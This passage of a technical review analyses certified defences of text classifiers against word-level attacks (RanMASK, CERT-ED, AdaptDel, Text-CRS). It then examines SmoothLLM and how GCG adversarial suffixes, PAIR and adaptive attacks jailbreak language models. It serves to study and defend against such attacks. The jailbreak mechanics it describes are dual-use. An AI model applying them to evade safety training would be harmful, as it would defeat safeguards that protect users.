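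At 90% masking, RanMASK's median radius was two words on IMDB film reviews but six on both a set of spam emails and a set of unreliable news articles. Six is the limit at that rate, so the votes on more than half of those texts must have been close to unanimous. RanMASK works well on long texts with many clues to the correct label, but sentiment remains difficult even in reviews that average 231 words.

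### Results against word and character attacks

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK with three existing programs. TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar word vectors, BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit the context, and DeepWordBug misspells words by changing, scrambling or deleting characters. They ran the tests on AG News, SST2, IMDB and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, first for undefended RoBERTa and then for RanMASK with a vote over 100 copies.

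| Dataset | Masking rate | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90% | 15.8 → 55.1 | 26.7 → 41.1 | 33.0 → 57.5 |
| SST2 | 30% | 5.4 → 12.9 | 6.2 → 11.4 | 17.0 → 27.5 |
| IMDB | 30% | 0.5 → 18.0 | 0.0 → 17.0 | 48.5 → 66.0 |
| SNLI | 15% | 3.9 → 21.5 | 0.6 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 23.0 |

RanMASK helped in every case, against both misspellings and substitutions, though the word-level attacks still succeeded on most texts outside AG News. Only the AG News model could also provide certificates, because the other three mask less than half of each text, and at that rate no vote could certify even one changed word.

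Zeng and colleagues used a language model to find words that look out of place, and masked those more often on the theory that an attacker probably put them there. On SST2, this raised accuracy to 23.4% under TextFooler and 41.7% under DeepWordBug. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this version, because the theorem's formula for Δ assumes that every set of visible positions is equally likely.

Part of the measured robustness arises because vote counts give attack programs little information. These programs change one word at a time and check whether the score of the correct label drops. If nearly every copy votes the same way, a single change barely moves the count, so the program can't tell which change to keep. Zeng and colleagues tested this by averaging the base classifier's raw scores instead of counting votes, which gives the attacker a much finer signal. With BERT on AG News, RanMASK at 5% masking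 kept 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler with voting but only 13.2% with averaged scores. SAFER fell from 78.6% to 26.1%, even though it had the advantage of using TextFooler's own synonym table. RanMASK at 90% masking fell only from 51.9% to 47.3%.

If defences were tested only with voting, 5% masking would look better than 90%, even though it offers no certificate and loses most of its robustness once the attacker gets a better signal. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for testing defences and voting for systems in use. Gietz and Kalita's results show the same effect. On AG News, MaskPure's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 53.5% with averaged scores and 84.0% when it revealed only the winning label.

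### Masking for search results

*RobustMask* uses masking to stop people from pushing a web page up the search rankings by editing it. It aims to prove that no passage outside the top K results can enter them after a limited number of word changes. The defender averages each passage's relevance score over masked copies, then checks whether the gap between the passage in place K and the next one is too large for an attacker to overcome. The paper reports certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their words.

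The proof behind that figure has more serious problems than RanMASK's. The attacker now wants to raise a score, so β becomes the average score of masked copies of the altered passage. This depends on the attacker's new words, but the defender has only the original passage to estimate it from. The printed theorem also divides the bound by the number of ways to mask the passage, which its proof doesn't justify. For a 40-word passage with four words visible, this makes the bound 91,390 times too small.

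Without these two steps, the 30% claim seems unattainable for most passages. The passages average 58 words, so 30% is about 17 words. At 90% masking with β = 1, the passage ranked Kth would need a lead of about 0.89 over the next one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The attack tests are more convincing. Keyword stuffing, which adds the search query's words to a passage, got passages into the top ten of an undefended BERT ranker in 92.9% of attempts. With 90% masking, it succeeded in 11.9%.

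### Changes to the number of words

All these certificates assume that the original and the altered text have the same number of words. An attacker can break that assumption by adding a word, deleting one, or splitting one with a space. Huang, Marchant and colleagues write that a single inserted word voids any certificate based on substitutions.

Zeng and colleagues accept this for deletions but argue that RanMASK can in theory cover insertions if a blank token is added to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word, so that both texts have the same length. But the theorem then compares the altered text with the padded original, whose vote shares may differ from those of the original. The defender also doesn't know where the insertions will be, and would have to certify the padded text for every possible place.

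## CERT-ED, AdaptDel and Text-CRS: inserted, deleted and reordered words

Adding "truly" to the front of "one of the best films made this year" moves every other word one place to the right. With a blank added to the end of the original to make the lengths equal, the two texts differ at all nine positions, so their Hamming distance is nine. That exceeds the maximum of six words that RanMASK can certify at 90% masking. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, so it counts the added word as one change.

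Published attacks already insert, delete and reorder words. BAE-I inserts words that BERT proposes, and CLARE combines insertions with other edits. *Text-CRS* describes an attack that removes words one at a time and cuts accuracy by an average of 51.78%. Another attack only reorders neighbouring words and lowers BERT's accuracy by an average of 15.4% over five datasets.

### Why deleting words is enough

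In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) certify robustness to edits within a given distance, using noise that only deletes. They developed the method for malware detection, where an attacker can add bytes to a program as well as overwrite them. Their smoothed detector reached 91% certified accuracy against any edits of up to 128 bytes, with about a thousand queries per file. *CERT-ED* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same noise to words and extends the proof from two labels to any number.

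The noise deletes each word independently with probability r and closes the gaps. The defender trains the base classifier on these shortened texts.

Deletions can protect against insertions because the noise often removes the attacker's word. If the attacker inserts one word, the noise deletes it with probability r, and the rest of the copy then has the same distribution as a copy of the original. In the worst case, every copy that keeps the new word votes against the winning label. The vote share at the altered text x′ is therefore at least

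p(x′) ≥ r × p(x).

If the attacker deletes a word, the original text is the altered text plus one word, so the argument for insertions applies with the two texts swapped and gives p(x′) ≥ (p(x) − (1 − r)) / r. A substitution is a deletion followed by an insertion, so chaining the two bounds gives p(x′) ≥ p(x) − (1 − r).

When there are several edits, the proof starts from the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words you can get from either text by only deleting words. For the original "a truly great film" and the altered text "a great movie", this is "a great", which leaves out "truly" and "film" from the original and "movie" from the altered text.

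Each deletion pattern that removes both leftover words from the original, with or without some common words, has exactly one partner, which removes "movie" and the same common words from the altered text. For example, deleting "a", "truly" and "film" from the original leaves "great", and so does deleting "a" and "movie" from the altered text. Partners leave the same remainder, so the base classifier gives both the same label.

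Partner patterns keep the same number of words but may delete different numbers, so their probabilities differ by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the two texts. Here the original has one more word to delete, so each pattern for the altered text is 1/r times as likely as its partner.

The remaining patterns keep at least one leftover word, and their total probability in the original text is 1 − r². In the worst case, they all vote for the winning label there, so the proof subtracts this probability from the label's share. If r is 0.9 and the winning label has 95% of the vote on the original text, its share on the altered text is at least (0.95 − 0.19)/0.9, or about 84%.

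This bound may be looser than necessary because different deletion patterns can leave the same words, especially in a text with repeated words. Other smoothing proofs use an exact worst-case calculation, which Huang and colleagues found intractable here.

### A certified radius, step by step

With d substitutions the two texts have the same length, and the lost overlap is at most 1 − r^d. With p₁ as a lower bound on the winner's vote share and p₂ as an upper bound on the runner-up's, the usual test for the top two labels becomes

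p₁ − (1 − r^d) > p₂ + (1 − r^d).

Solving for d gives the certified radius in CERT-ED's second theorem, rounded down to a whole number:

d = log_r( (2 + p₂ − p₁) / 2 ).

Suppose the noise deletes 90% of the words, p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.05. The fraction is 0.55, and its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, so the radius is five edits. After five substitutions the winner still has at least 54% of the vote. A sixth could reduce that to 48%.

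The radius covers any mixture of edits, since Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case. The same vote is safe against six edits if the attacker can only insert words and 21 if the attacker can only delete them. Moving a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, but the bound is the same as for one substitution, because the texts still have equal lengths and share all but one word. The vote in the example is therefore safe against moving any five words, although a radius of five edits alone would guarantee safety against only two moves.

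RanMASK's lost overlap is also roughly 1 − r^d, so RanMASK and CERT-ED have the same largest possible radius at each noise rate. CERT-ED covers more kinds of change for the same vote share.

### CERT-ED compared with RanMASK

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on the same five datasets as their retrained RanMASK, with 5,000 noisy copies per text and 95% confidence. The table shows ordinary accuracy in per cent and the median certified radius, which is measured in edits for CERT-ED and in substituted words for RanMASK. SatNews contains satirical and genuine news articles, and LUN is the set of unreliable news articles.

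| Dataset | Average words | Noise rate | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Radius, RanMASK | Radius, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.84 | 93.91 | 93.33 | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47 | 86.87 | 88.26 | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02 | 97.65 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16 | 97.91 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22 | 90.10 | 92.07 | 7 | 8 |

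CERT-ED does slightly better on the four sets of longer texts. On IMDB, with 95% of words masked or deleted, RanMASK's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while CERT-ED keeps 85.58%. After masking, a 231-word review still has 231 tokens, about 219 of them masks, and Huang and colleagues suggest that so many masks may confuse the base classifier. Deletion leaves only about 12 words.

RanMASK does better than CERT-ED on short news items. At a 90% rate on AG News, its median radius is four words, against three edits for CERT-ED, and its accuracy is slightly higher. Masking preserves the text's length and the spacing between the surviving words, which probably matters more when only four words survive.

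To compare the two kinds of radius, Huang and colleagues also count the texts each certificate covers, given a vocabulary of 50,265 words. On SatNews, CERT-ED covers up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK at the same certified accuracy. A small difference in radius can produce a ratio this large, because each additional edit multiplies the count by several million. When both systems have a radius of two on IMDB, CERT-ED covers about three times as many texts. The count also understates the practical difference, because RanMASK covers no text with an inserted word.

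One of the paper's examples is a spam email with a certified radius of three edits. The CLARE attack got the email past an undefended model with two edits, so the certificate rules out that attack and any other two-edit attack on the smoothed model.

As with SAFER's synonyms, some edits inside the certified radius change the correct label. If a film review is certified against two edits, the classifier gives it the same label after someone adds "not", even if that word reverses the review's verdict.

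### Attacks that insert words

CERT-ED beat RanMASK on all five datasets against the three attacks that substitute or misspell words. Against the two attacks that can insert words, it did worse on AG News and IMDB. Under CLARE, one of these two, accuracy on AG News was 67.9% for CERT-ED and 77.3% for RanMASK, even though only CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions.

Huang and colleagues blame the time limit. They stopped any attack that had not succeeded within ten minutes and counted it as failed. CERT-ED processes shorter texts and runs about three times faster, so the attacker could try more changes in that time. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK.

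A later test supports this explanation. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) allowed two hours per text and at most 3,000 queries. On 200 IMDB reviews, CERT-ED and RanMASK scored 69.0% and 68.0% under BAE-I, compared with 71.1% and 81.9% in the earlier test. Under CLARE, they scored 67.5% and 68.0%. The small differences between the two methods in the later test could easily be chance.

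### A deletion rate that depends on length

The best deletion rate depends on the length of the text, so any fixed rate is a compromise between short and long texts. At a 99% rate, less than half a word of an AG News text remains on average, and CERT-ED's accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing among the four topics. At the same rate, it correctly labels 84% of the longer SpamAssassin emails, with a median radius of 25 edits.

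AdaptDel instead raises the rate with length. For a text of h words, the rate is

r(h) = max( r_min, 1 − k/h ),

where r_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is roughly the number of words to keep. With r_min at 90% on IMDB, Huang and colleagues set k to 23. The noise then deletes about 90% of a 231-word review and 95% of a 460-word one, leaving about 23 words in each case. Shorter reviews stay at 90%, since a lower rate would shrink their radius.

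This rule gives the attacker some control over the noise, because inserting or deleting a word changes the length and therefore the rate. Suppose a badly designed rule deletes 90% of a 299-word text but 99% of a 300-word text. Adding one word cuts the average copy from about 30 words to three. If the base classifier needs ten words to recognise spam, almost every vote for "spam" disappears. The fixed-rate proof would allow for losing at most a tenth of those votes, because it assumes that, once the new word is deleted, each copy is as likely as before.

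The new proof keeps the partner patterns but allows for the change of rate. If the rate goes from r to r′, the ratio between partners' probabilities now depends on m, the number of words they keep, through the factor

ρ^m, where ρ = r(1 − r′) / (r′(1 − r)).

When the rate rises, ρ is below 1, so copies that keep many words lose more probability than copies that keep few. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the winning label's votes come from the copies that lose the most. Finding those copies is a version of the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose deletion patterns whose total probability at the original text meets a target and whose total probability at the altered text is as low as possible. Taking the patterns in order of the ratio of their probability at the altered text to their probability at the original text, lowest first, gives a valid bound.

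The bound holds for any deletion rule, but if the rule depended on the words themselves, the defender would have to check every neighbouring text. If the rule depends only on length, all texts with the same numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions share one bound, so exactly five edits require at most 21 bounds.

The algorithm printed in the paper returns the first radius that fails, the same error as in RanMASK's algorithm. The error doesn't seem to have affected the results. At r_min = 50%, the median region on IMDB covers no edits, whereas the printed algorithm would have given almost every correctly labelled review a radius of at least one.

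A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and chooses how many words to keep in each group by searching for the largest radius that still meets a target for certified accuracy. The target is 40% on Yelp and 75% on the other datasets.

The table gives the mean certified radius, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. RanMASK and CERT-ED use a fixed rate of 90%, and AdaptDel uses 90% as its minimum.

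| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.61 (57.15%) | 0.75 (58.57%) | 0.99 (56.98%) | 0.77 (56.22%) |
| IMDB | 2.33 (86.87%) | 2.35 (88.26%) | 2.86 (87.99%) | 2.77 (88.06%) |
| SpamAssassin | 5.09 (97.65%) | 5.03 (97.81%) | 6.25 (97.73%) | 12.35 (96.93%) |
| LUN | 4.83 (97.91%) | 4.94 (98.20%) | 5.65 (97.88%) | 10.69 (95.09%) |

AdaptDel's mean radius is 14% to 32% larger than CERT-ED's. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on SpamAssassin and LUN but adds only 3% on Yelp, where there are five labels and more than half of the reviews get no useful certificate from any of the systems. The gains are largest for long texts. Among the shortest quarter of LUN articles, AdaptDel+ does worse than the other systems. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an unstable search.

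AdaptDel reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts covered, but this comes more from heavier deletion than from adapting the rate. The comparison is between AdaptDel+ and CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate. CERT-ED also reports results at a fixed 95% rate, including a median radius of ten edits on SpamAssassin with 97.81% accuracy. Against that setting, the advantage of AdaptDel+ shrinks from 34 orders of magnitude to about six, roughly the effect of one extra edit, and its accuracy is almost a percentage point lower.

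### Text-CRS and its four distances

*Text-CRS* has a separate certificate for each kind of edit. It pads or cuts every text to a fixed number of slots, n, and represents each word by a vector. Any edit then becomes a rearrangement of the slots, a change to some of the vectors, or both. For example, deleting a word replaces its vector with a blank and moves the blank to the end.

| Change | Noise | What the certified radius measures |
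|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | Total steps down the synonym lists |
| Reordering | Random shuffling within groups of words | Total number of positions moved |
| Insertion | A full shuffle, plus Gaussian noise on the vectors | Positions moved, and the Euclidean length of the change in the vectors |
| Deletion | A full shuffle, plus random blanking of vectors | Positions moved, and the number of words blanked |

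A reader with the synonym lists can convert the substitution radius into a number of words. Closer synonyms are on lower steps, and a setting ε controls how quickly their probability falls with each step. With vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 23 steps. That covers 23 substituted words if the attacker uses synonyms on the first step, but only two if the attacker uses synonyms on the tenth.

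For reordering, the radius is λ(p₁ − p₂), where λ is the size of the groups the noise shuffles. If the noise shuffles a whole 40-word text, the same vote shares give a radius of 36 positions. Swapping two neighbours moves each of them by one place, so the certificate covers 18 such swaps. It also covers moving one word 18 places, because the 18 words it passes each shift by one.

The insertion and deletion radii are much harder to convert. Deleting the first word of a text that fills all n slots sends the blank n − 1 places to the end and moves each of the other n − 1 words by one place. The words and blank move 2(n − 1) places in total, but the certificate allows at most n. Huang and colleagues conclude that for texts of more than two words, the deletion and insertion certificates don't guarantee safety against even one arbitrary edit, so they left Text-CRS out of their experiments. For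 insertion, the certified Euclidean length is also shorter than the largest distance between two word vectors, so the certificate can't cover every word an attacker might insert.

Their calculation assumes that the text has no padding. Deleting the first word of a text that fills less than half the slots can stay within the limit on movement. The limit also seems to come from the formula, not the noise. After a full shuffle, a copy's distribution depends only on which words the text contains, so reordering the text can't change the vote. A proof that used this fact could drop the limit on movement and state the deletion radius as a plain number of words, but the base classifier would get no information about the original word order.

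Across AG News, Amazon and IMDB, *Text-CRS* reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks. The average combines certificates with different units, so it can't be compared with CERT-ED's or AdaptDel's radii.

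## SmoothLLM: perturbing prompts to stop jailbreaks

A jailbreaker writes the whole prompt and wants a language model to answer it, whereas the attackers in the previous sections change a text so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues released GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that automates one kind of jailbreak. It appends a string of characters to a forbidden request and uses the model's gradients to improve the string until the model complies. This string, called an adversarial suffix, usually reads as gibberish. With its default settings, GCG makes about 256,000 queries to the model for each suffix.

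Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, found that small changes easily disable these suffixes. They randomly altered characters in suffixes that GCG had produced for two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Altering 10% of a suffix, or nine or ten characters for the average length of 95, cut the attack success rate to below 1% for some types of noise. In the main text, they attribute this result to inserting characters and altering blocks, but in a figure caption they attribute it to replacing characters.

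The forbidden request is much less fragile than the adversarial suffix. A model can usually still read a sentence with a typo in every tenth character, so it can refuse it. SmoothLLM relies on this difference by adding light noise, which should disable the suffix but leave the request clear enough for the model's safety training to work.

### The algorithm

The defender makes N copies of the prompt and alters a fraction r of the characters in each. Robey and colleagues tested three types of noise. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen character, a swap replaces each chosen character with a random one, and a patch replaces an unbroken run of characters. The noise can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

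The model answers every perturbed copy of the prompt, and a judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers, so a tie counts as a successful defence. The model and the judge together act as a base classifier with two labels.

SmoothLLM can return an answer that its own judge has marked as a jailbreak. In the GCG tests, this mark means only that the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a useful answer to a harmless question gets it too. The vote therefore determines whether SmoothLLM answers or refuses, and ordinary questions are answered because most of their copies receive an answer.

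Robey and colleagues use the same judge to run the vote and to score the defence. The defence always returns an answer that matches the vote, so the reported success rate is the share of attacks for which most copies produce answers without a refusal phrase. If the model apologised and then complied, both the defence and the scoring would count the answer as safe.

The SmoothLLM paper also describes a variant meant to give better answers to ordinary questions. It marks a prompt as a jailbreak only if all or nearly all of its perturbed copies jailbreak the model, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. As printed, this rule would defeat the defence, because when noise disables an adversarial suffix, the vote comes out as safe and the attacker would get the answer to the original attack. The variant's reported attack success rates are as low as those of the standard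 version, so the software probably uses a different rule. A later system based on SmoothLLM answers the original prompt only when the vote favours answering.

### Results on the models of 2023

Robey and colleagues ran the main tests on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests released with GCG. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of the requests with Vicuna and about 51% with Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when SmoothLLM used swaps and more than six copies of each prompt.

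Even with two copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two copies at a noise rate of 10%.

| Model | No defence | Insertion | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama 2 | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

The rule for ties explains part of this effect. With two copies, an attack has to succeed on both, so a suffix that survives the noise 30% of the time succeeds only 9% of the time. Patch perturbations do worse, probably because a patch can fall entirely on the request and leave the suffix intact.

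GCG needs access to a model's gradients, but a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Suffixes found on Vicuna succeeded 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, 24.9% on Google's PaLM 2 and 5.6% on GPT-4. SmoothLLM reduced all three rates to below 1%. For this test, Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of N and r and reported the best one for each model. A defender who has to choose the settings before seeing the attacks might do worse.

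A comparison with other defences, on a different set of requests, used ten copies and 5% noise. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model finds highly improbable, also cut both rates to 1%, without any voting. Gibberish is easy to detect, so success against GCG is weak evidence that a defender needs smoothing. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to write fluent prompts, but PAIR still succeeded on 47% of requests to the defended Vicuna.

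The keyword judge can also make the defence look worse than it is. At a noise rate of 20%, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. That reply is harmless, but the judge marked it as a jailbreak because it contains none of the listed phrases. With four or fewer copies, this sometimes made the measured attack success rate rise as the noise increased. Robey and colleagues advise keeping the noise low enough for the prompt to stay readable, which also limits the loss of ordinary performance.

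*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker effect when comparing SmoothLLM with its own defence. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 8.6% on a smaller version of Vicuna and from 49.4% to 0.8% on Llama 2, but only from 19.4% to 12.0% on Qwen2.5, a newer model. GCG found fewer working suffixes for Qwen2.5, and those may have been harder to disrupt, but the judge may also have counted some confused replies as jailbreaks. Either way, the near-zero rates on Vicuna and Llama 2 won't necessarily hold for another model.

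### Attacking the defence directly

The suffixes in these tests came from attacks on undefended models. A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about SmoothLLM and designs the suffix to work despite it.

Robey and colleagues prove that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly. GCG needs a gradient, which measures how a small change to the input would affect the output. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient because it randomly perturbs copies of the prompt and then takes a yes-or-no vote.

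An attacker can try to get around this with a surrogate, a similar system that does have gradients. The obvious surrogate averages GCG's objective over many noisy copies of the prompt. This fails because language models read text as tokens, which are short chunks of text, and changing a few characters can change the number of tokens. The gradients for different copies then have different dimensions and can't be added. Robey and colleagues therefore built a surrogate that replaces random tokens instead of random characters, so the number of tokens stays the same. Suffixes they optimised against this surrogate did no better than ordinary ones against SmoothLLM with ten copies.

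This evidence is useful but limited, since the suffixes may have failed because the surrogate was a poor match for the defence. They were trained to survive replaced tokens, not misspelled ones, and swapping a single character can split a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. The missing gradient also offers little protection against attackers who don't need one. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to SmoothLLM using only the model's replies, its success rate rose on all four models they tested, for instance from 52% to 60% on Vicuna.

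### The k-unstable assumption

Robey and colleagues also derive a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. The formula assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if k or more characters of the suffix are changed and succeeds otherwise, regardless of any changes to the request.

Let m be the number of characters in the prompt and m_S the number in the suffix. With swaps, the defender alters M characters, where M is rm rounded down, and every set of M positions is equally likely. The chance that exactly i of them fall in the suffix comes from the same kind of counting that gives RanMASK's lost overlap. A random replacement can also happen to match the original character, so the formula needs a second factor, b(i), which is the chance that at least k of the i replacements differ from the originals. The vote share for "safe", or the chance that one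 noisy copy stops the attack, is then

p = Σ b(i) × C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where i runs from k to M, or to m_S if the suffix is shorter than M. The copies are independent, and SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of them stop the attack:

Pr[SmoothLLM stops the attack] = Pr[ Binomial(N, p) ≥ N/2 ].

The original paper has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i). This must be a misprint, because with C(M, i), p would be about 0.00002 or less for every k in the example below, whereas Robey and colleagues plot high probabilities of success.

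The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which the suffix made up about 95. At a noise rate of 10%, the defender alters 16 characters, and about nine of them fall in the suffix on average. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the formula gives these probabilities of stopping the attack:

| k | One copy | Vote over ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
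| 11 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

Voting over ten copies makes the more likely outcome for a single copy nearly certain, whether that outcome is stopping the attack or failing to stop it. When k is 12, a single copy is more likely to fail, so drawing more copies would only make the defence worse.

The result is therefore very sensitive to k. A defender who thinks k is 8 would expect to stop 99% of attacks, but would stop only 4% if k were 11. Robey and colleagues plot the formula for k = 2, 5 and 8, all of which give good results at 10% noise. At 5% noise, only eight characters would be altered, and if k is 8, all of them would have to land in the suffix. The chance of that is below 1% for each copy, so the vote would almost never stop the attack.

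Patches are less sensitive to k because a patch usually falls entirely inside the suffix or entirely outside it. In the same example, about half of the patches fall entirely inside. A patch stops the attack with probability 0.57 if k is 8 and 0.55 if k is 12, and voting raises these probabilities to only 0.79 and 0.73. Patches would be the safer choice against a suffix with a large k, although swaps did better against the suffixes in the experiments.

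The real suffixes seem to have been more fragile than the formula suggests. If every suffix took nine changes to fail (k = 9, about 10% of its length), 17% of the attacks on Llama 2 would get past SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% swaps. The measured rate was below 1%, so most of the suffixes probably fail after fewer than nine changes.

Taken literally, the definition of k-unstable can hardly be true of any suffix, because it requires every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail. If GCG can find a second working suffix of that length for the same request, and the two differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. This flaw matters little in practice, because random noise has almost no chance of turning one working suffix into another. Still, the assumption should cover only the strings that the noise is likely to produce.

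### How this differs from a classifier's certificate

Robey and colleagues call their result a certificate, but it is a different kind of guarantee from those of SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED. The proofs for those three methods start from the measured vote on the input text and cover every change the perturbation model allows.

SmoothLLM's formula predicts the outcome of the vote on an attacked prompt from k, not from a measured vote. Because k describes how one suffix interacts with one model, the formula has no certified radius and gives no guarantee for any other suffix. The attacker chooses the suffix and has an incentive to look for one with a high k. If the suffix isn't k-unstable, the formula doesn't apply, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out.

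RanMASK's proof relies on copies that hide all of the attacker's words, whereas SmoothLLM leaves about 90% of the attacker's characters in place and relies on the damaged suffix failing to jailbreak the model. At 10% noise, two prompts that differ in a single character have a lost overlap of about 0.9, which is too large to certify even that one change.

This is also why SmoothLLM can work with ten copies when the certified classifiers use thousands. Even if all ten copies vote the same way, the lower bound on the vote share is only 0.63 at 99% confidence. SmoothLLM never calculates this bound, so it can use little compute and keep the prompt readable, but it does not guarantee protection against unknown attacks. Other researchers have since certified smoothed detectors of harmful prompts without assuming that suffixes are k-unstable.

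Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches "are not directly comparable". They point out that a classifier predicts one label while a language model generates text of any length, and that many smoothing methods use continuous noise. But SmoothLLM's vote is between two labels, and RanMASK also uses discrete noise. The larger difference is that SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack.

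Lin and colleagues offer a version of the guarantee without k. They show that the vote fails with probability at most ε if the chance p that one copy gets a refusal satisfies

p ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

With ten copies and a 1% chance of failure, the bound requires p to be at least 0.98. Lin and colleagues call their bound tight, but the binomial formula gives the same protection at a p of about 0.78. The bound also gives no way to estimate p for a new attack. To connect p to the noise rate, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals rise at a minimum rate L as the noise increases, which is again an assumption about how fragile the attack is. They call L a Lipschitz constant, though that term normally refers to a maximum rate of change, not a minimum.

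### Allowing some altered suffixes to work

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption. They ran GCG and PAIR against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests, and measured how often the attacks still worked after random changes. The success rate fell steeply at first and then flattened out above zero. If every suffix were k-unstable with the same k, the rate would have stayed level up to k changes and then dropped to zero.

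An exponential curve, a·e^(−bi) + c, models the attack's success rate after i changes to the prompt. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted values are a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. The curve gives a success rate of 4.4% after six changes and 2.0% after ten, and it never drops below 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the shape by supposing that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each random change has the same chance of breaking one of them, success falls by a constant factor with every change. That chance is about 31% for this curve. The constant c is the share of successes that remains no matter how many characters change. Some of that share may be judging error, since Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that it depends on how the judge reacts to each model's output.

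Their replacement for k-unstable allows for these leftover successes. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once the noise has changed at least k of its characters, the altered prompt still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The definition covers only the strings that the noise produces, so a second working suffix elsewhere doesn't violate it. The chance that one copy stops the attack is then at least

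p ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k altered characters fall in the suffix].

The voting formula stays the same. Setting ε to zero gives the original result, apart from the small chance that a replacement matches the original character.

The SmoothLLM paper gives an example in which an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve for attack success falls to 5% between five and six changes to the suffix, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and 10% noise alters 24. The chance that at least six of these are in the suffix is 0.978. Multiplying by 0.95 gives p, the probability that a single altered copy stops the attack, a value of at least 0.929. A vote over ten copies then stops the attack with probability 0.99998.

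By Kumarappan and Mehrotra's formula, two copies are enough to reach the 95% target, although they write that ten are "typically sufficient". The defence succeeds with probability 0.929 with one copy and about 0.995 with two, because the attack then has to succeed on both.

This method works poorly with patches. For patches on Llama 2, the curve has a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043, so it levels off at 4.3% and doesn't fall to 5% until 28 changes. The defender alters only 24 characters, so the example has no solution with patches. An ε below 0.043 would be impossible to reach with any number of changes.

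### Which way the old formula errs

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the original assumption gives "overly conservative guarantees", which understate the protection the defence provides. The assumption is conservative for suffixes with fewer than k changes, because it counts all of them as working attacks. Many would fail, so the defence would do better than the formula predicts.

For suffixes with at least k changes, the assumption has the opposite effect and makes the defence look stronger than it is. It treats all these suffixes as harmless, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra's main finding is that some still work. In their example, setting ε to zero lowers the calculated chance of a failed vote from about 2 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100 million. If the true residual rate is 5%, the old formula could understate the risk by a factor of nearly a thousand.

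Averaging the fitted curve over the number of altered characters that fall in the suffix gives a success rate of about 2.3% per copy. The old assumption gives 2.2% for k = 6, because its two errors happen to almost cancel. They would not cancel as closely for other values of k, because the number of copies counted as working attacks rises with k.

"Conservative" might also mean that a defender who insists on zero attack success would need a very large k, which would give a weak guarantee. But if the attack success rate levels off above zero, no k is large enough, and the original theorem doesn't apply. A defender who uses it anyway, with a k at which attack success is merely low, gets an optimistic approximation.

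### What ε says about the next attack

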